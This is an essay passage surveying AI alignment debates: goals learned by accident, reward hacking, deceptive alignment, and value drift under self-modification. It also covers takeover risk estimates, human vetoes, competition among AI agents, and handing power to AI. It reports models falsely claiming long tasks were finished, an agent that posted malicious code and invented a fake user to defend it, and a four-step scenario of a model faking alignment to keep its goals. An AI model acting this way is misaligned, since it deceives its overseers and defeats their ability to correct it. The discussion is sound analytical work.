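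The balance would probably differ between industries. Developers have good reason to make a counselling model kind, but less reason to work on the character of a model that schedules lorries. Davidson suggests training a programming model inside a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them.

A model can also learn a goal that nobody intended. In one well-known case, researchers wanted a neural network to identify tumours, but it learned to identify the rulers that appeared beside them in photographs. The critic who raised extinction thinks more powerful systems may learn goals that people can't even understand. The ruler example supports only part of that, because the network learned something unintended but people can easily understand what it learned. An understandable goal could still do a lot of harm, for example if a model learned to satisfy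 users instead of helping them.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes something similar in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, said they had finished and played down the problems, despite having been trained in good character. When asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted at once that they hadn't. The essay attributes these failures mainly to grading, since graders who can't distinguish good work from work that looks good will reward both.

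This is mostly one heavy user's experience with unusually hard tasks, and the essay gives a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year. But it predicts that similar faults will persist on questions where experts often disagree and nobody can easily check the answer, which is true of many moral questions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a more general explanation. A simple score has to stand in for everything people value, so a model can raise its score by sacrificing whatever the score leaves out.

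Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, regard the method as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for getting a high score and doesn't teach it to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test and then invented a second user to defend it.

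Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would be in charge and nobody could stop them. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his estimate of "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human.

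These figures are one expert's judgement, and they are more about who is in control than whether the AI systems are kind. But if models learn to please graders, some of their apparent kindness may exist only because graders like it.

### From one model to the next

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks today's models are mostly well behaved but still worries about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he compares what Claude 3 Opus and a median person would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He would probably choose Claude's wishes, though he calls it a close decision. He is most worried about a process with four steps:

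1. Developers train models on long tasks, such as running a company, where money and influence help.
2. With enough of this training, a model becomes an agent that pursues its own goals over long periods.
3. The agent wants to keep those goals, so it pretends to have the ones its developers want.
4. Since the agent behaves well, training no longer changes its goals, however bad they are.

In 2024 Hubinger gave this process a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. By late 2025 he thought developers had done too little training of this kind to test the prediction. He gives the simulated vending business as an example of a dangerous training task. Training on it would reward whatever made money, including dishonesty towards rivals and suppliers.

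Hubinger also expects bad characters to become harder to spot. A weak model that plays an evil machine tends to copy obvious science fiction villains. A stronger one may act as it predicts a real superintelligence would, and hide its aims much better. A model with a good character that outgrows its human examples also has to predict how a superintelligent Claude would behave, because the training text describes many kind people but includes nothing written by a real superintelligence. Stories about benevolent machines might improve that prediction, and developers could keep training the model's character as it becomes more capable.

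A reply titled *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* is more hopeful. It argues that each new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so developers can set its values early and then maintain them. The reply compares this to a mathematical proof by induction, with Claude 3 Opus as the first case. But each step of such a proof is certain, whereas a new model might not keep its predecessor's good values. If each model had a 95% chance of keeping them, they would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations; at 99%, the chance would be about 90%.

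Expert opinion and recent tests give some support to both sides. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected, but that he still puts the existential risk from AI at 5% or higher. Jan Leike of Anthropic told the same publication that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in its recreated break-in, but they still often did severe harm, and a developer wouldn't want to pass on such a model's values.

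### When a model examines its own values

A powerful model might also revise its own values. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book about the danger of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Part of its online material, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, argues that this could remove whatever kindness the model had. An agent uses its present preferences to decide which preferences to keep. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but people who understand this don't spend all their time donating sperm, because they would rather love a few children. An AI system could likewise understand exactly what its developers wanted and still prefer something else.

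The argument's example is curiosity. People explore partly because they enjoy it. A system that could calculate which experiments were worth running wouldn't need the enjoyment, and might delete it unless the system was fond of being curious. It might also delete kindness, if kindness was only an impulse that was rewarded during training.

How likely good values are to last depends on what form a model's kindness takes. If the model cares whether strangers are well off, it has a reason to protect that concern, just as a loving mother would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her children. If it just splits every sum evenly, it might drop the habit after noticing that an even split sometimes leaves less for everyone. GPT-4o's choices in the economic games looked more like a habit of splitting evenly. Reflection could therefore preserve kindness in one model and remove it from another,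 and we can't reliably tell from the games which would happen in a given model.

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI system with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, people could avoid an AI takeover without working out how to give AI systems good values. But the future would then depend on the values of the people giving the instructions.

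### Trusting models that change their minds

Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems because they can reflect. Nearly every past society did things we now find appalling, so ours probably does too. For example, we may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and we may later mistreat digital minds. People often ignore moral arguments even when they can't answer them. An AI system that followed good arguments might correct mistakes that people would keep making, but one that made today's values permanent would make those mistakes permanent too.

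Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand these decisions to AI systems yet. Besides having stable preferences, the systems would need to behave well even when they could get away with misconduct, or researchers would need to verify their motives by examining their internal workings. The systems should also be willing to keep revising their values and be better than people at philosophy. They should already have made good decisions when less was at stake, for instance in running a company. Early results from the simulated vending businesses are discouraging.

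The philosophy requirement may be the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about the right answers, and a model trained to produce work that looks good might pass this test by impressing them, without having found any moral truths or caring about them.

Keeping a human veto would offer some protection. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and expects the AI system to be right in most disagreements. The veto could still be worthwhile, because blocking a good decision may do much less harm than allowing a bad one. Suppose a bad decision would do 100 units of permanent harm, while blocking a good one would cause a delay that does 1 unit of harm. The veto is then worthwhile if the system is wrong in more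 than about 1% of the cases where people would use it. If the two harms are equal, the system has to be wrong in more than half of those cases for the veto to be worthwhile. Bentham's Bulldog also expects many decisions to be too urgent for people to keep up, which would make the veto less useful.

### Whether kind agents can compete

Even if some AI systems stay kind, less kind ones may end up with most of the power. For example, two groups might start with equal wealth and earn the same return on it. If the selfish group reinvests everything and the kind group gives away 1% of its wealth each year, the kind group will own less than 1% of the total after 500 years.

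The kind group could avoid this by reinvesting everything for 500 years and then becoming generous, though that wouldn't help anyone who needed it sooner. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith discusses the general idea, which he credits to Christiano and calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that agents with good values can gather resources the same way their rivals do and differ only in how they finally use them.

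Carlsmith suspects that this assumption is false in important ways. A good agent may refuse to lie, steal, or use a strategy that causes great suffering. It may also need to protect fragile human beings, or stop to think while a reckless rival acts. The case that worries him most is an agent with "locust-like" values, which just wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

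Two countries in an arms race can both gain from a treaty because neither wants to waste money on weapons. A treaty with the locusts wouldn't work because consuming resources is their goal. Other agents would have to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful, and Carlsmith finds that prospect frightening because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. A commenter thought it about 80% likely that defenders will have the advantage in space, and so estimated that ignoring the locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%.

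Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more optimistic because he thinks harsh competition helped create human kindness. Groups of people who cooperated could defeat people who fought alone. Competition also doesn't always produce a single winner. Many species of plankton share the ocean, for example, partly because when one becomes common, others evolve to counter it. Millidge thinks a world of many competing AI systems might similarly develop trust and ways to punish cheats.

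But people adopted rules such as "don't steal" partly because they couldn't calculate each time whether stealing would benefit them. Millidge accepts that AI systems might be able to make that calculation, and would then cooperate only as long as it benefited them. They might also cooperate with one another but not with us, just as people cooperate on a huge scale but keep chickens in factory farms. Human kindness evolved largely among people who needed each other, and powerful AI systems may not need people.

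In the simulated disaster game, copying the top earner spread stinginess in a single group but could spread fair sharing in a large, mixing population. A future with many AI systems could therefore favour either selfish or fair ones, depending partly on who deals with whom and whom selfishness harms.

### One model's values everywhere

If one model makes decisions all over the world, its moral mistakes will affect people everywhere. Different people make different mistakes, so someone often objects, as some people objected to slavery when most accepted it. A world governed by copies of one model might have no powerful dissenters.

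Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan. If three models each had an independent 10% chance of approving a terrible plan, all three would approve it only once in a thousand cases. But models learn from much of the same text, which could give them the same flaw. In that case, all three would still approve the plan 10% of the time.

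Bentham's Bulldog would also like an early handover to be reversible, through a legal process that lets people take back power. This process would be easy to use if AI systems only advised the government, but much harder if they also ran the economy and the courts, because people would then need the systems' cooperation to remove them.

### Self-government under better judges

Even if models judged better than people and continued to do so, people might still have reason to keep control. According to Wells, Christiano thinks a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. Bentham's Bulldog is less troubled by people losing control, since voters already leave most decisions to representatives and few people object to children having no vote. On this view, democracy may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. Digital minds may also far outnumber people in the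 future, and denying them political rights would then exclude many more beings than a handover would.

However, voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up. If a man's wise sister chose his job, home and wife, he might be happier than if he had chosen for himself, but he could still reasonably complain that the choices weren't hers to make. His complaint would be weaker if she had only stopped him from mistreating his dog. Similarly, people have a strong claim to decide how they live, but a much weaker claim to decide how animals or distant digital minds are treated.

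Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise that roughly follows this distinction. People would control the solar system, and AI systems would decide what to do with most of the rest of space. Most people might be happy with that, since few have any plans that involve distant galaxies. But the AI systems would eventually be powerful enough to break the agreement, so people would have to rely on them to keep it.

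One reader who discussed Forethought's note suggested a fixed term of office instead, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. The reader asked Claude whether a more powerful version of itself would accept such a role. Claude said it would be extremely hesitant, would take power only if necessary to prevent a catastrophe, and would work towards handing it back. We would want a temporary ruler to answer this way, but a model that had only learned to sound trustworthy would probably say the same.
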